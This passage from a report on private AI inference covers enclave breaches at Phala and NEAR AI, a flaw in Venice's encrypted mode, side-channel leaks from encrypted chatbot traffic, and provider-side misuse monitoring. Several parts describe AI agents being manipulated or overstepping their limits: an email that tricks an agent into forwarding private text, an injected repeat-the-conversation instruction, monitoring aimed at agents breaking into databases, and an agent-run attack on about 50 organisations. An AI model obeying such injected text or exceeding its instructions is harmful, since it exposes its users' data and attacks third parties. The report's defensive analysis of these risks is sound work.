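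The attack did not reach machines that get their keys through Phala's blockchain-based service, because changes to those machines go through a different process. The attacker also probed some of the machines that run Phala's platform but, according to Phala, did not alter any. The post-mortem therefore gives no reason to think that chatbot prompts leaked in June.

### A production server in developer mode

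Prompts leaked from Phala in the thefts that Dragos uncovered in November. Miller, who reviewed the private inference companies that month, reports that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. The intruder also had to get through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the enclave. Miller thinks the enclave should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly.

Miller writes that the three providers OpenRouter removed were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. OpenRouter had supplied most of Phala's traffic and has sent it none since 11 November.

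Three removed providers are too few to show that companies using enclaves are breached more often than others, even though one of the three used enclaves and such companies carry at most 0.5 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic. Phala's failure is better evidence that a company can buy the right hardware and still not switch on the hardware's protections.

People outside Phala had noticed similar problems before. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had reported that Phala's customer traffic was passing through software left in development mode. In May, *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry run by Miller, warned that every model Phala itself hosted ran on a development version of dstack's operating system. That version included remote login, and a start-up script installed a key that let Phala's staff log in as administrator.

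The attestations in this case were genuine and accurately identified a version of the software that let the operator log in, so an app that accepted that version's fingerprint would not have flagged a problem. Phala could have removed the login by switching to the production version, which has none. Neither Miller's review nor the registry shows that the November intruder used this login, so the two problems may be separate.

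### How an intruder got inside NEAR AI's enclave

NEAR AI's breach happened in the same month, but in this case the enclave's protections were switched on. NEAR AI runs models with SGLang, an open-source model server. SGLang has a control function that replaces a model's parameters and can run the data it receives as code. Operators are supposed to protect this function with an administrator password, but Miller found that NEAR AI's published configurations never set one. The only remaining barrier was a proxy, a program that passes permitted requests to the model server, and a bug in the proxy let an outsider's request through.

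The attacker ran code on one server and could have watched prompts as the model processed them, including those sent in confidential mode. From that server the attacker moved into other parts of NEAR AI's systems. NEAR AI (2026) lists what it has confirmed in its incident report of 9 November:

- The attacker downloaded names and email addresses for about 100 users of its Private Chat app, with plan and balance details for some of them.
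- The attacker took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that ran outside the enclaves.
- Logs exposed the API keys of two customers.

NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files. It cancelled all login sessions, replaced its credentials, and installed a fix for SGLang on every model server. It also took Private Chat offline. The company had already decided to retire the app, so people who want to chat with its models now need another company's software.

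The agents' owners lost old conversations because the older system had stored them. The compromised model server didn't keep text, so it exposed only prompts that passed through it while the attacker was there. Accounts differ on how long that was. NEAR AI says the attacker could have seen prompts on 8 November, while Miller places the attack between 6 and 8 November, so people who used the service on the 6th or 7th can't be sure they were unaffected.

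In its report, NEAR AI acknowledged that confidential computing doesn't protect against "a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". But it blamed the breach on a flaw in SGLang and left out the missing password and the faulty proxy, both of which were NEAR AI's responsibility. A customer who read only the report might conclude that any company using SGLang would have suffered the same breach.

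The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) reports that NEAR AI had not said which versions of SGLang were affected or whether the SGLang project had released its own fix. NEAR AI told users who hadn't heard from it that they didn't need to do anything, but it did not say whether it had contacted the people whose prompts passed through the server.

Brave's assistant, Leo, now runs the model GLM 5.3 Flash at NEAR AI, and the company has not said whether the affected server handled any Leo chats. The configuration file that Miller cites for the missing password is the one for GLM 5.3 Flash. The server software for that model therefore lacked the password, though this doesn't show that the attacker reached Leo's chats.

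Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) describes another problem involving SGLang. A mismatched setting triggered a bug that exposed pages of the KV cache, the model's stored calculations for a conversation, between requests. Cloudflare did not present the service as running in an enclave, but an enclave would not have prevented the leak. When many users share one model server, the hardware can't separate one person's text from another's because it is all inside the same protected area.

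### The unprotected key in Venice's encrypted mode

Venice's E2EE mode is meant to keep Venice from reading conversations. In an article about the partnership behind it, NEAR AI promised that neither company would see the prompts. A security researcher known as KTibow reported in November that the design did not fully support that promise.

The user's software encrypts the prompt for the enclave and sends a public key, which the enclave uses to encrypt the answer. In Venice's format, which NEAR AI designed, that public key travels outside the encrypted part of the request. Venice's server rewrites this unencrypted part of every request before forwarding it, so an insider or intruder there could substitute their own key and read the answers. KTibow added that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction telling the model to repeat the conversation so far, which would expose the user's words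 too.

KTibow described a weakness but reported no known theft. An attacker has to alter requests to exploit it, and someone who only copied the encrypted traffic still couldn't read it. E2EE mode is therefore still better than Venice's ordinary mode, though it doesn't yet justify its name. A safer format would put the user's key inside the encrypted part, where no company along the way could change it. Anyone who chose E2EE mode for protection against Venice itself should check whether Venice has made this change before relying on it.

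### Who looks for these mistakes

Volunteers and companies with an interest in a particular service do most of the checking of the code behind NEAR AI, Phala and Venice, apart from an audit of dstack by the firm zkSecurity. They can check a lot because much of the code is public and attestations link it to the running machines. They usually look for anything the operator could change without affecting the attestation.

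The app maker teemoon has reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July, dozens in all. Its reviewers noted in August that SGLang's control functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy stood between those functions and the internet. They did not notice that one of the functions could run code or that the proxy had a bug, and teemoon later wrote that its audits had missed both steps of the attack.

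The August note should have been enough to prompt a fix, since setting a password doesn't require proof that somebody can get past the proxy. Miller doesn't say whether anyone at NEAR AI read it. Nobody there had to respond to a volunteer reviewer like teemoon, whereas Meta responded to all 28 findings in the audit it commissioned from Trail of Bits, including those it chose not to fix.

Miller's registry shows the uses and limits of automatic checks. A program requests attestations from each provider every day and tests several links in the chain, such as whether the attestation contains a fresh random number. On 5 May, a stricter app that Miller recommends detected NEAR AI answering with a Qwen model when the user had asked for DeepSeek V3.1, a substitution few people would have noticed from the answers.

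But the registry was a poor guide to which services would run into trouble. Of the 22 entries it tested in May, only one, a model in Venice's E2EE mode, passed every automatic check. Many of the others failed because they were unavailable or did not provide the expected evidence. NEAR AI earned one of the two best overall ratings, but only if people used the stricter app. The ratings mainly concern whether an operator could secretly change the software, not whether the approved software has bugs. The registry also inherited a shortcut from Phala's checking code, which read verdicts from Nvidia and Intel without checking their signatures. The page discloses this and warns that a pass doesn't prove that a service is private.

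Juraj Bednar, who had built his own program for encrypting requests to Venice, wrote two of the four volunteer reviews that missed Venice's flaw. The reviewers may have missed it because they concentrated on whether the encryption was correct, while the problem was in what the designers had left unencrypted. Four reviews of the same code are less reassuring than they sound, because the reviewers can all overlook the same problem.

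Miller sees these incidents as part of a wave of AI-assisted attacks and research. If AI tools make flaws easier to find, companies have less time to act on a public warning before somebody exploits the flaw, so a slow response to volunteers is more dangerous than it used to be.

### Signs that an outsider can check

A useful audit report is recent, identifies the version examined, lists the findings and explains what the company did about each. The scope matters as much as the date. An audit of dstack tells readers little about a company's own proxy, its monitoring dashboard or the settings of its model server, and attackers got in through those parts in November. The word "Audited" on a home page is very weak evidence without a link to the report.

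The public code should match the version that is running. To check this, the user's app should compare the fingerprints, and someone outside the company should be able to rebuild the software. The configuration files need to be public too. NEAR AI's were, so teemoon could see that a password was missing and Miller could work out what had gone wrong. Publishing these files may also help attackers, but if a company hides them, its customers have to rely on the company's own explanation after a breach.

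**The service should not run in debug or developer mode.** Checking the hardware's debug setting isn't enough, because a development version of the operating system can run with that setting off. The software's name can reveal a development version. The names of Phala's development versions began with "dstack-nvidia-dev", while the production names left out "-dev". A person who doesn't want to read attestations can look for the service in Miller's registry or ask the company whether its staff can log in to the machines that handle prompts. An answer that mentions only company policy is a bad sign.

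A published breach shouldn't automatically rule a company out. OpenRouter says some of the providers affected in November have not posted anything publicly, so customers can learn less about them than about Phala or NEAR AI. A good report includes how the intruder got in, how long they stayed, who noticed and which users were affected. Repeating the same kind of mistake is a worse sign than disclosing a breach. Phala's June report was unusually frank, but outsiders had warned about development software on its servers before the November breach, and for now that counts against relying on Phala for sensitive text.

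Phala said in February that it was evaluating a formal bug bounty programme, but Miller still knew of none there in November. Apple paid $150,000 for a flaw in Private Cloud Compute, but someone who finds a comparable flaw at one of the smaller services can't currently count on being paid for reporting it. Where a bounty exists, its scope is worth checking, because a company may pay for flaws in one product and exclude another.

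## What stays visible outside the enclave

A private AI service still learns a good deal about its customers, even if its chips and software are secure, because it has to bill them and deliver their answers. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* is unusually specific about what the company sees. For each request, this includes the user's network address, the time, the amount of data, the model name and the number of tokens in the prompt and the answer. Tinfoil also has the customer's account and billing details. In its chat app, it learns whether an automated safety check flagged a conversation. The cloud companies that carry the traffic also see the addresses, times and amounts of data.

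An investigator could tell from such records that someone used a chatbot for three hours on a particular night, and roughly how much they wrote. The records don't contain the subject of the conversation, but the pattern of the encrypted traffic can sometimes reveal it.

### How encrypted traffic reveals a topic

A chatbot writes one token at a time, and most services send each piece of the answer as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the letters but not how many there are, because an encrypted packet is as long as the text inside it plus a fixed amount. Suppose the fixed amount is 100 bytes and the answer is "See a doctor today". Counting the spaces, the four packets are 103, 102, 107 and 106 bytes long. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network can subtract 100 from each and get 3, 2, 7 and 6. "See a lawyer today" would produce the same lengths. In a longer answer, though, each sentence must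 also make sense after the one before, which rules out many possibilities.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained a language model to turn token lengths back into sentences. They also gave it sample answers from the target chatbot, since chatbots tend to repeat certain phrases. The model accurately reconstructed 27 per cent of the answers and inferred the topic of 53 per cent. The weakness affected ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, among others. Cloudflare responded by adding random padding to its own AI products. It also noted that an eavesdropper can't check a guess, and so can't tell an accurate reconstruction from a fluent but wrong one.

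### Whisper Leak

An eavesdropper can identify the subject of a conversation without reconstructing any words. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets and trained programs to pick out the money laundering conversations. They scored the programs on finding those conversations without raising false alarms. The best program scored above 98 per cent for many of the models, but only 71 to 84 per cent for Google's and Amazon's.

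Real surveillance is harder because few people discuss the target topic. The researchers therefore projected their results to a case with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. In that projection, the eavesdropper could still find at least a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the 28 models.

The second half of that projection is shaky because the researchers had at most 11,716 unrelated conversations per model, and finding no false alarms among that many is compatible with a true rate of one in 4,000. Suppose an internet provider monitors a million unrelated conversations and 100 about money laundering. It would correctly flag 20 people, but at that rate it would also flag 250 others. A list of 270 names could still be useful to a government willing to investigate them all.

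OpenAI and xAI introduced countermeasures in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or never replied. According to Microsoft, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure cloud both add a string of random length to each piece of a streamed answer. In a test on one model, this padding lowered the eavesdropper's score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent, and Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk.

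That judgement is more reasonable than it seems from the small drop, because a few points matter a lot when the topic is rare. For another result in the study, with a score of 93.4 per cent, the projection was about 98 false alarms in every 100 flags when the eavesdropper tried to find a tenth of the target conversations. But an eavesdropper who watches the same person for months can combine many weak hints, and the study did not test this.

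### Apps and agents that still leak

Chatbots run by companies such as OpenAI and Google now have better protection than many outside apps built on their models. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of setting up an AI app and found full defences in only one, the companies' own chatbots. A model provider may pad its answers, but an outside app typically removes the padding and sends the text to the user in small pieces. The padding therefore has to extend to the user's device.

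Researchers recovered about 70 per cent of the information in conversations with medical and legal apps. They had practised on the same apps with similar questions from narrow collections, so an ordinary conversation that moves between topics would probably be harder to recover.

AI agents, which work through a task in several steps, produce more traffic to analyse. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded teams of agents doing ten kinds of task, including contract analysis and clinical reasoning. From a single agent's traffic, their program identified the kind of task in 67 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. From the whole team's traffic, it was still right more than half the time when it used the timing of requests and ignored the amount of data, so padding alone would not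 hide what an agent is doing.

The same study recorded 60,000 ordinary exchanges with ten models. The program used only the answers' packets to sort prompts into six broad categories, such as summarising or writing code, with 67 per cent accuracy. The experiments used small models on the researchers' own server and, for the ordinary exchanges, only 60 different prompts, so they are better evidence that the leak persists than of how well an eavesdropper would do on the open internet.

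### What it costs to hide the pattern

Padding each piece of text uses a little extra data and leaves the timing visible. Sending several tokens together, known as batching, hides more but makes the answer appear in bursts. In McDonald and Bar Or's simulations, groups of five tokens removed most of the risk for most models, although the score for one OpenAI model fell only from 98.2 to 94.8 per cent. A service can also send the whole answer at once, but the user then has to wait for it and an eavesdropper can still see its total length.

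Dummy packets keep the text flowing smoothly but double or triple the traffic. The strongest defences send data at a constant rate whether or not there is anything to send. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) cites one such defence for the anonymity network Tor that increased data by 135 per cent and delay by 78 per cent, which few chat services would accept. Tinfoil pads its streamed answers so that packet sizes don't depend on the text, but it still lists timing and total volume among the things others can see.

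All these defences work only if the service applies them properly. Users can add a VPN so that whoever runs a café's Wi-Fi can't see which service they are contacting. The VPN company then sees the name of the service and much the same traffic pattern, so users have to trust that company instead.

### Guessing another customer's prompt

Any customer of the same service can exploit another timing leak, even without seeing the victim's network traffic. Model servers often keep the KV cache, the stored calculations for a prompt, and reuse it when another prompt begins with the same words, so the second answer starts sooner. If Bob sends a prompt and gets an unusually quick reply, he can infer that somebody recently sent one with the same beginning.

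In *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), reusing 1,447 tokens cut the wait to 37 per cent of normal, and reusing 2,119 cut it to 22 per cent. Bob has to guess the beginning exactly, so the danger is greatest for long texts with few unknowns, such as a standard form where he lacks only the name. According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), the signal's strength also depends on model size, hardware and how busy the server is.

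Most providers now keep different customers' caches apart, but a gateway can undo this. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested one model each at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025. None of the three shared caches between accounts when customers connected directly, but customers who came through OpenRouter shared a cache at all three because OpenRouter sent everyone's requests under its own account. Groq's replies included the number of tokens read from the cache, so an attacker wouldn't have needed to measure response times. At OpenAI, the problem affected only 4.8 per cent of the test requests. Caches were separate again for customers who gave OpenRouter their own account key for the provider.

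An enclave shields the cache from the host but doesn't change how quickly the answer arrives. The usual remedy is a salt, a value that works like an invisible first word on each customer's prompts, so no two customers' prompts match. Verma and Servan-Schreiber (2026) explain in *Architecting secure prompt caching* that a private service needs a stricter version because if Tinfoil chose the salt, it could submit guesses in a customer's name and time the replies.

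Tinfoil's software creates a secret on the user's device and sends it, encrypted, to the enclave. Customers who use other software without setting a secret are protected from one another but not from Tinfoil. Because their caches are separate, customers can't share the savings when they send the same text. The cache is also a small exception to the promise that nothing remains after the answer. Tinfoil's *Prompt caching* says that unused entries usually disappear within minutes but can last for hours.

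### Separating the person from the prompt

A relay run by a second company, as in Apple's system, can hide the user's network address from the AI service, provided the two companies don't combine their records. The relay adds a short delay and another company to pay.

A relay hides a user's identity better when combined with an enclave, because the operator can't read names in the prompt either. But logging in still identifies the user through their account, so the service also needs a way to confirm that a user has paid without learning who they are.

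The blind signatures behind Apple's tickets can also hide which customer of a paid service sent a request. A customer buys 100 tickets with an ordinary bank card and later sends one with each request through the relay. The service knows who bought tickets, but not whose ticket it is receiving. If 500 people bought tickets that month, a request could have come from any of them. If only three did, the tickets provide little anonymity. The service also can't itemise bills, easily replace lost tickets or review one customer's history after a complaint. The user still has to trust the app not to attach an identifier of its own.

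Paying with a voucher bought for cash is simpler but gives weaker privacy. The service doesn't learn the customer's name from the payment, but a lasting account still links all the customer's requests. A single visit from a home network address could then connect the entire history to a household.

### Memory, searches and outside tools

Some features send the text itself out of the enclave. Saved chats are the easiest to protect. Tinfoil encrypts its chat backups with a key kept on the user's devices and stores them with ordinary cloud companies, which can't read them. A user who loses the key and hasn't set up recovery also loses the chats. NEAR AI's older system kept agents' histories outside the enclaves, where an intruder took them.

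A web search has to reach a search company in readable form. Tinfoil sends queries to Exa without the user's account name or network address, under a zero-data-retention agreement. Exa still reads the query, and users must trust it to keep the agreement, which is the kind of trust that enclaves are supposed to replace. An optional filter can remove personal details from queries, but it may miss some and doesn't check the addresses of web pages that the model opens. Maps in Tinfoil's chat load directly from Apple, which receives the location and the user's network address.

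Data that an agent sends to **outside tools** leaves the enclave's protection and is subject to the rules of the tools' operators. Many agents connect to these tools through MCP, a common standard for linking models to other software. If an email account is connected, a malicious message can contain instructions that trick the agent into forwarding private text to a stranger. Attestation would not reveal the problem, because the enclave would be running exactly the approved software. An agent program on the user's own laptop may also save prompts to an unprotected log file.

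### An agent books a medical appointment

Suppose a woman asks an agent to find a dermatologist near her office who can check a changing mole on Thursday. She also asks it to book the visit, add it to her calendar and tell her manager she will be away. The model runs in an enclave, and searches and maps work as they do at Tinfoil. Her calendar and email are ordinary accounts.

| Who | What they learn | What they don't learn from this task |
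|---|---|---|
| Owner of the Wi-Fi network | Which AI service she contacted, when and how much data passed; perhaps the kind of task | The text |
| AI service | Her account, network address and token counts | The mole, the clinic and the messages |
| Search company | "Dermatologist changing mole" and the district | Her name and network address, unless the query includes them |
| Map company | The clinic's location and her network address | The reason for the visit |
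| Clinic and its booking company | Her name, contact details, the time and the reason given | The rest of the conversation |
| Calendar company | The title, time and place of the entry | Anything the agent left out |
| Email company and manager | The message about her absence | Anything the agent left out |

The enclave kept the request from the AI service, but several other companies learned parts of it. How much they learned depended mostly on the agent's wording. The agent could have searched for "dermatologist" without mentioning the mole, called the calendar entry "Appointment" and told the manager only that she would be out on Thursday morning. An agent that shows each outgoing message before sending it lets the user make these changes, though this is less convenient.

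### What a court can obtain

A company can't hand over text that it never had in readable form. Tinfoil says it could be made to produce account, billing, usage, security and support records, as well as encrypted chat backups without the keys. An order like the one that made OpenAI produce 20 million conversations would therefore yield much less. A court might still order the company to keep usage records that it normally deletes. Investigators can also go to the clinic or the email company in the example, which hold readable text.

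Countries differ on whether a court can make a company change its software, and the law is often unsettled. In 2016 a US judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone, so no appeals court decided the question.

Tinfoil argues that it would struggle to add a secret backdoor to its enclaves, because users' apps would either reject the altered version or find it in the public log. This is a strong defence against an order to secretly target one person. But a backdoor could look like a routine bug fix, and someone would have to spot it in the code.

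Some orders would leave no trace in the log. A provider could send altered code to one person's browser when they open the chat page, or a data centre's owner could let investigators tamper with a machine. A secrecy order might forbid the company to warn anyone. Tinfoil promises to try, where the law allows, to notify users before disclosing their data, but it has no warrant canary (a regularly renewed statement that a company has received no secret orders).

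Developers can reduce the risk by setting their app to accept only versions that someone they trust has reviewed. The app would then refuse an unreviewed update containing a backdoor, but it would also refuse urgent security fixes until they were reviewed.

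## Detecting misuse when the provider cannot read prompts

A company that can't read its customers' prompts can't give a court readable copies, but it also can't search the prompts for signs that someone is planning a cyberattack. AI companies usually use software to check each request as it arrives. Many also store conversations for a while so that software, and sometimes staff, can look for patterns. An enclave that deletes each prompt after answering it prevents this later search, and so does a promise of zero data retention (ZDR), if the company honors it.

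### Harms that show only across conversations

According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

Suppose a program scores each request for risk and blocks anything above 7. Over a month, one account asks about a security weakness, remote access and security tools. These questions score 4, 3 and 5, so all three get answers. A program that adds up the account's scores would get 12 and could raise an alert if the threshold were 10. But a company's security tester might ask the same three questions, so the total is only a reason to look more closely, and a reviewer who can't read the text can't do that.

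Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against about 50 organisations, an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials across sessions. The case is good evidence that such operations exist, but it doesn't show how many others went unnoticed.

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of business conversations with its most capable models, even for customers with ZDR agreements. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain cases, such as when software has flagged it. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. The terms for less capable models didn't change, so Anthropic evidently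 thinks the danger depends on what a model can do.

Many businesses declined to use the first of these models, Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models' reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its secret questions.

In August Anthropic still called retention essential for catching attacks that span several requests. Within weeks it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor without retention until a replacement was ready. Either Anthropic thought it could tolerate the risk from those customers for a few months, or it feared losing them.

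### Private Safety Processing

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems examine related interactions together for signs of misuse (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Under Zero Data Retention, the prompts and answers stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

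If the software finds a possible risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the activity, but none of the text. OpenAI uses this information to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can compare it with its own records. The customer can also show OpenAI some of the text, for example to appeal or to explain that the work was legitimate.

The only content OpenAI staff can still see is images that software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. The law requires AI companies to report apparent abuse material, so OpenAI keeps flagged images for a person to review and report, even if the customer has ZDR. This exception predates Private Safety Processing and does not cover text.

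The preview didn't explain how OpenAI's software reads content that only the customer can decrypt. The customer's key server might release the key to a scanning program in an enclave after checking the enclave's attestation, much as a model's owner can release the key that decrypts the model's parameters. But the preview didn't mention enclaves or attestation, and OpenAI left the technical details for a white paper planned for September. Without attestation, customers have to trust OpenAI's claim that its staff can't see the text.

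### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) as its replacement for the June policy. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a business can keep its conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials. Any alert goes to the customer, whose staff investigate.

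EFS reached public beta in November. Pogorelec reports that its alerts, called Safety Cases, contain no prompts or answers. A company can feed them into its existing system for security warnings. The monitoring also looks for customers' own AI agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the monitoring instead of Anthropic.

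| | Private Safety Processing | EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | Customer's infrastructure, or encrypted storage at OpenAI (in development) | Customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | Customer, in the version with storage at OpenAI | Customer, if it chooses this |
| Who receives alerts | Customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity | Customer, without prompts or answers |
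| Who investigates | Customer, though OpenAI can act on the signal | Customer |
| Who can use it | Eligible business and API customers | Eligible organisations |

Customers have to switch on each of the three protections in EFS separately: storage in the customer's account, customer-held keys, and review without Anthropic's staff. Some features also stop working under EFS. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists batch processing, which handles large numbers of requests in the background, among the services that accept no new work.

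The same documentation has a general clause that lets Anthropic keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic doesn't explain there how the clause applies to conversations in a customer's own storage. A business with confidential records should have its contract specify this.

Both schemes stretch the meaning of "zero data retention" (ZDR). The AI company may keep nothing, but the customer now stores a copy of each conversation, which a thief could steal or a court could demand. Ordinary ZDR doesn't require that copy. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that neither company had addressed whether a court could demand such logs in a lawsuit against the AI company itself.

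The customer also takes on the work of investigating. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research says that zero data retention (ZDR) moves this burden without removing it. A small business may lack the staff that a large bank already has for this work.

### Scanning is still surveillance

Software has to read a conversation to search it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* therefore distinguishes between keeping text from a company's employees and keeping it from the company's systems. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed the exact criteria its software applies, so either could widen the search without customers noticing. A search that begins with cyberattacks could expand to include copyright infringement or, under government pressure, political protest.

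Limiting what leaves the scanner protects the text of a conversation, but the scanner's output can still reveal something private. With 20 categories and five levels of severity, the scanner could send only 100 different signals, far too few to carry the text. But if one of the categories were self-harm, the label and the account name together would reveal what the person wanted to keep private.

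A monitoring system can also leak what it reads. MiniMax blamed its security monitoring for storing and opening links from customers' prompts, including prompts marked ZDR. In a workplace, the employer receives the alerts. EFS keeps employees' conversations away from Anthropic's staff but puts a complete record of them in the employer's cloud account.

The best technical answer is to publish the scanning rules and attest to them. The scanner would run inside the enclave, and the hardware would compute a fingerprint of the scanner's code, its list of categories and the parameters of the classifier that sorts text into those categories. The fingerprinted code would let only a category and a severity leave the enclave. If the operator added a category, the fingerprint would change, and the user's app could refuse to send anything until someone had reviewed the new rules.

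Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, favours building safeguards on attestation but lists software updates as an unsolved problem. Companies may need to change a scanner quickly when a new threat appears, but outsiders need time to review each change.

People can't work out what a published classifier will flag by reading the millions or billions of numbers it consists of. They could learn more if an auditor tested it on thousands of lawful conversations about protests, illness or security research, then published how many it flagged and the classifier's fingerprint. If the audit ran inside an enclave, the operator could keep the classifier secret.

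Attested rules would limit surveillance but not end it, since software would still decide whom to report. They would also depend on everything else in the enclave. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* states that users can't yet fully verify any private AI cloud, so for now a provider can publish a rule but can't fully prove that the enclave follows it.

### Could a blind service shelter serious abuse?

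People who worry about abuse object to services that scan nothing. The operator of such a service would never learn that a customer was planning an extortion campaign or trying to make images of child abuse, and could give the police little help afterwards. US law requires companies to report child abuse material they know about, but doesn't require them to search for it. The operator could therefore obey the law without ever making a report.

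Defenders of private services can reply that some safeguards still work when the operator can't read the text. The model can refuse a request, and a scanner inside the enclave can read the whole conversation. Most private services for individuals also run open-weight models, which anyone can download and use without monitoring, so closing those services would prevent little misuse.

That second reply is weaker for the strongest closed models, because their owners can still control who uses them. If such a model gives substantially more help with an attack than any downloadable one, offering it without monitoring creates a new risk. The case for monitoring across conversations is strongest for such models and weak for a small model used to write letters.

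Child abuse images raise a different problem because a person may need to review them before they are reported. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting these images. A private service could run a similar classifier inside its enclave. But OpenAI has a person review each flagged image before reporting it, and a private service that did the same would need a way to release readable images from the enclave. It could then also release an innocent image, such as a photograph of a child's rash that a parent meant to show a doctor. Measured code could restrict release to images the classifier flags, but the classifier's mistakes would still expose private photographs.

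### How well does the monitoring work?

OpenAI and Anthropic gave no figures in their announcements for how much misuse their systems catch or how often they flag innocent customers. When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared, soon after the preview of Private Safety Processing, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. The large banks and other businesses that Anthropic quotes in support of EFS praise their control over the data, not the system's ability to detect attacks.

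False alarms are a serious concern because misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of a million accounts are planning attacks, and the software catches 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other accounts, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one alert in 12 is correct. A reviewer who can read the conversations can clear many innocent accounts, but a provider that sees only the category and severity of each alert must either act on weak evidence or ask the customer to investigate.

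Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers still help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. EFS keeps that step but gives it to the customer's staff. This makes sense when an employee or a thief is misusing a company's account, but it doesn't help if the company itself is responsible for the misuse.

CBINEWS reports that Gogia considers the technology feasible because security teams have for decades worked with signals derived from other data. Gogia thinks the hard part is verifying it. This is an expert's opinion about similar systems, not a test of either product.

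There is more published material about the image classifier, including a model card (OpenAI, 2026) that covers its evaluation, its performance for different demographic groups and its known limitations. But even excellent results for images would be weak evidence that Private Safety Processing works, because a tester can judge an image on its own, whereas an attack may emerge from a month of ordinary-looking questions.

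### People without a security department

Neither company has extended its scheme to individuals. Axios reports that OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing for eligible business and API customers, and that its ZDR controls don't apply to Free, Go, Plus or Pro accounts. Anthropic excludes consumer plans from its older ZDR arrangement and offers EFS only to organisations.

EFS would be hard to adapt because it relies on the alert going to someone other than the person who caused it. A bank's security team can question an employee, but if the owner of a personal account is planning an attack, an alert to that account only warns the attacker. Alerts would be more useful against harms the owner doesn't want. A message that someone has stolen a password, or that an agent has tried to enter another company's database, could work like a bank's fraud warning.

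Private Safety Processing would be easier to adapt because OpenAI receives a signal and can act on it without the customer's help. Tinfoil already receives a similar signal from its chat app.

A wrongly flagged individual would still be worse off than a business. A company can have its own lawyers and engineers examine the records before deciding what to disclose. A nurse who had asked about fatal doses of a drug might have to choose between losing the account and showing the conversation to a stranger. A second, more careful model could review the appeal inside the enclave, but then no person would check the decision. Tetali lists appeals as an open problem.

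Monitoring across conversations also requires knowing which ones belong to the same person. The anonymous tickets that Apple uses, and that a paid service could sell, are meant to prevent that. A service that uses such tickets can check each conversation separately but can't connect a question asked on Monday with another asked on Thursday. If the owner of a powerful model insists on monitoring over time, its users will have to give up that anonymity, even if no employee reads what they write.

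## What private inference costs one person

Running a model in an enclave raises the cost of an answer in three ways. Encryption slows the machine, so each hour of rent buys fewer tokens. The provider needs recent server chips, which are expensive. And a person who wants a whole machine to themselves also pays for the time it sits idle between questions. Idle time costs much more than the slowdown, but people can avoid paying for it by sharing an enclave with other customers.

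### The slowdown on one chip

In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran the open-weight model Llama 2 on Intel servers in four ways: directly on the hardware, in an ordinary virtual machine, in a confidential virtual machine (TDX) and in a process enclave (SGX). The main test used 1,024 input tokens and 128 output tokens.

On a single processor, SGX slowed the model by about 5 to 6 per cent and TDX by about 6 to 11 per cent. Some of TDX's slowdown comes from running in a virtual machine rather than from encryption, since an ordinary virtual machine was already 2 to 5 per cent slower than the bare hardware. Across the single-processor tests, throughput (tokens produced per second) fell by less than 10 per cent in most cases, and latency (here, the wait for each token) rose by less than 20 per cent.

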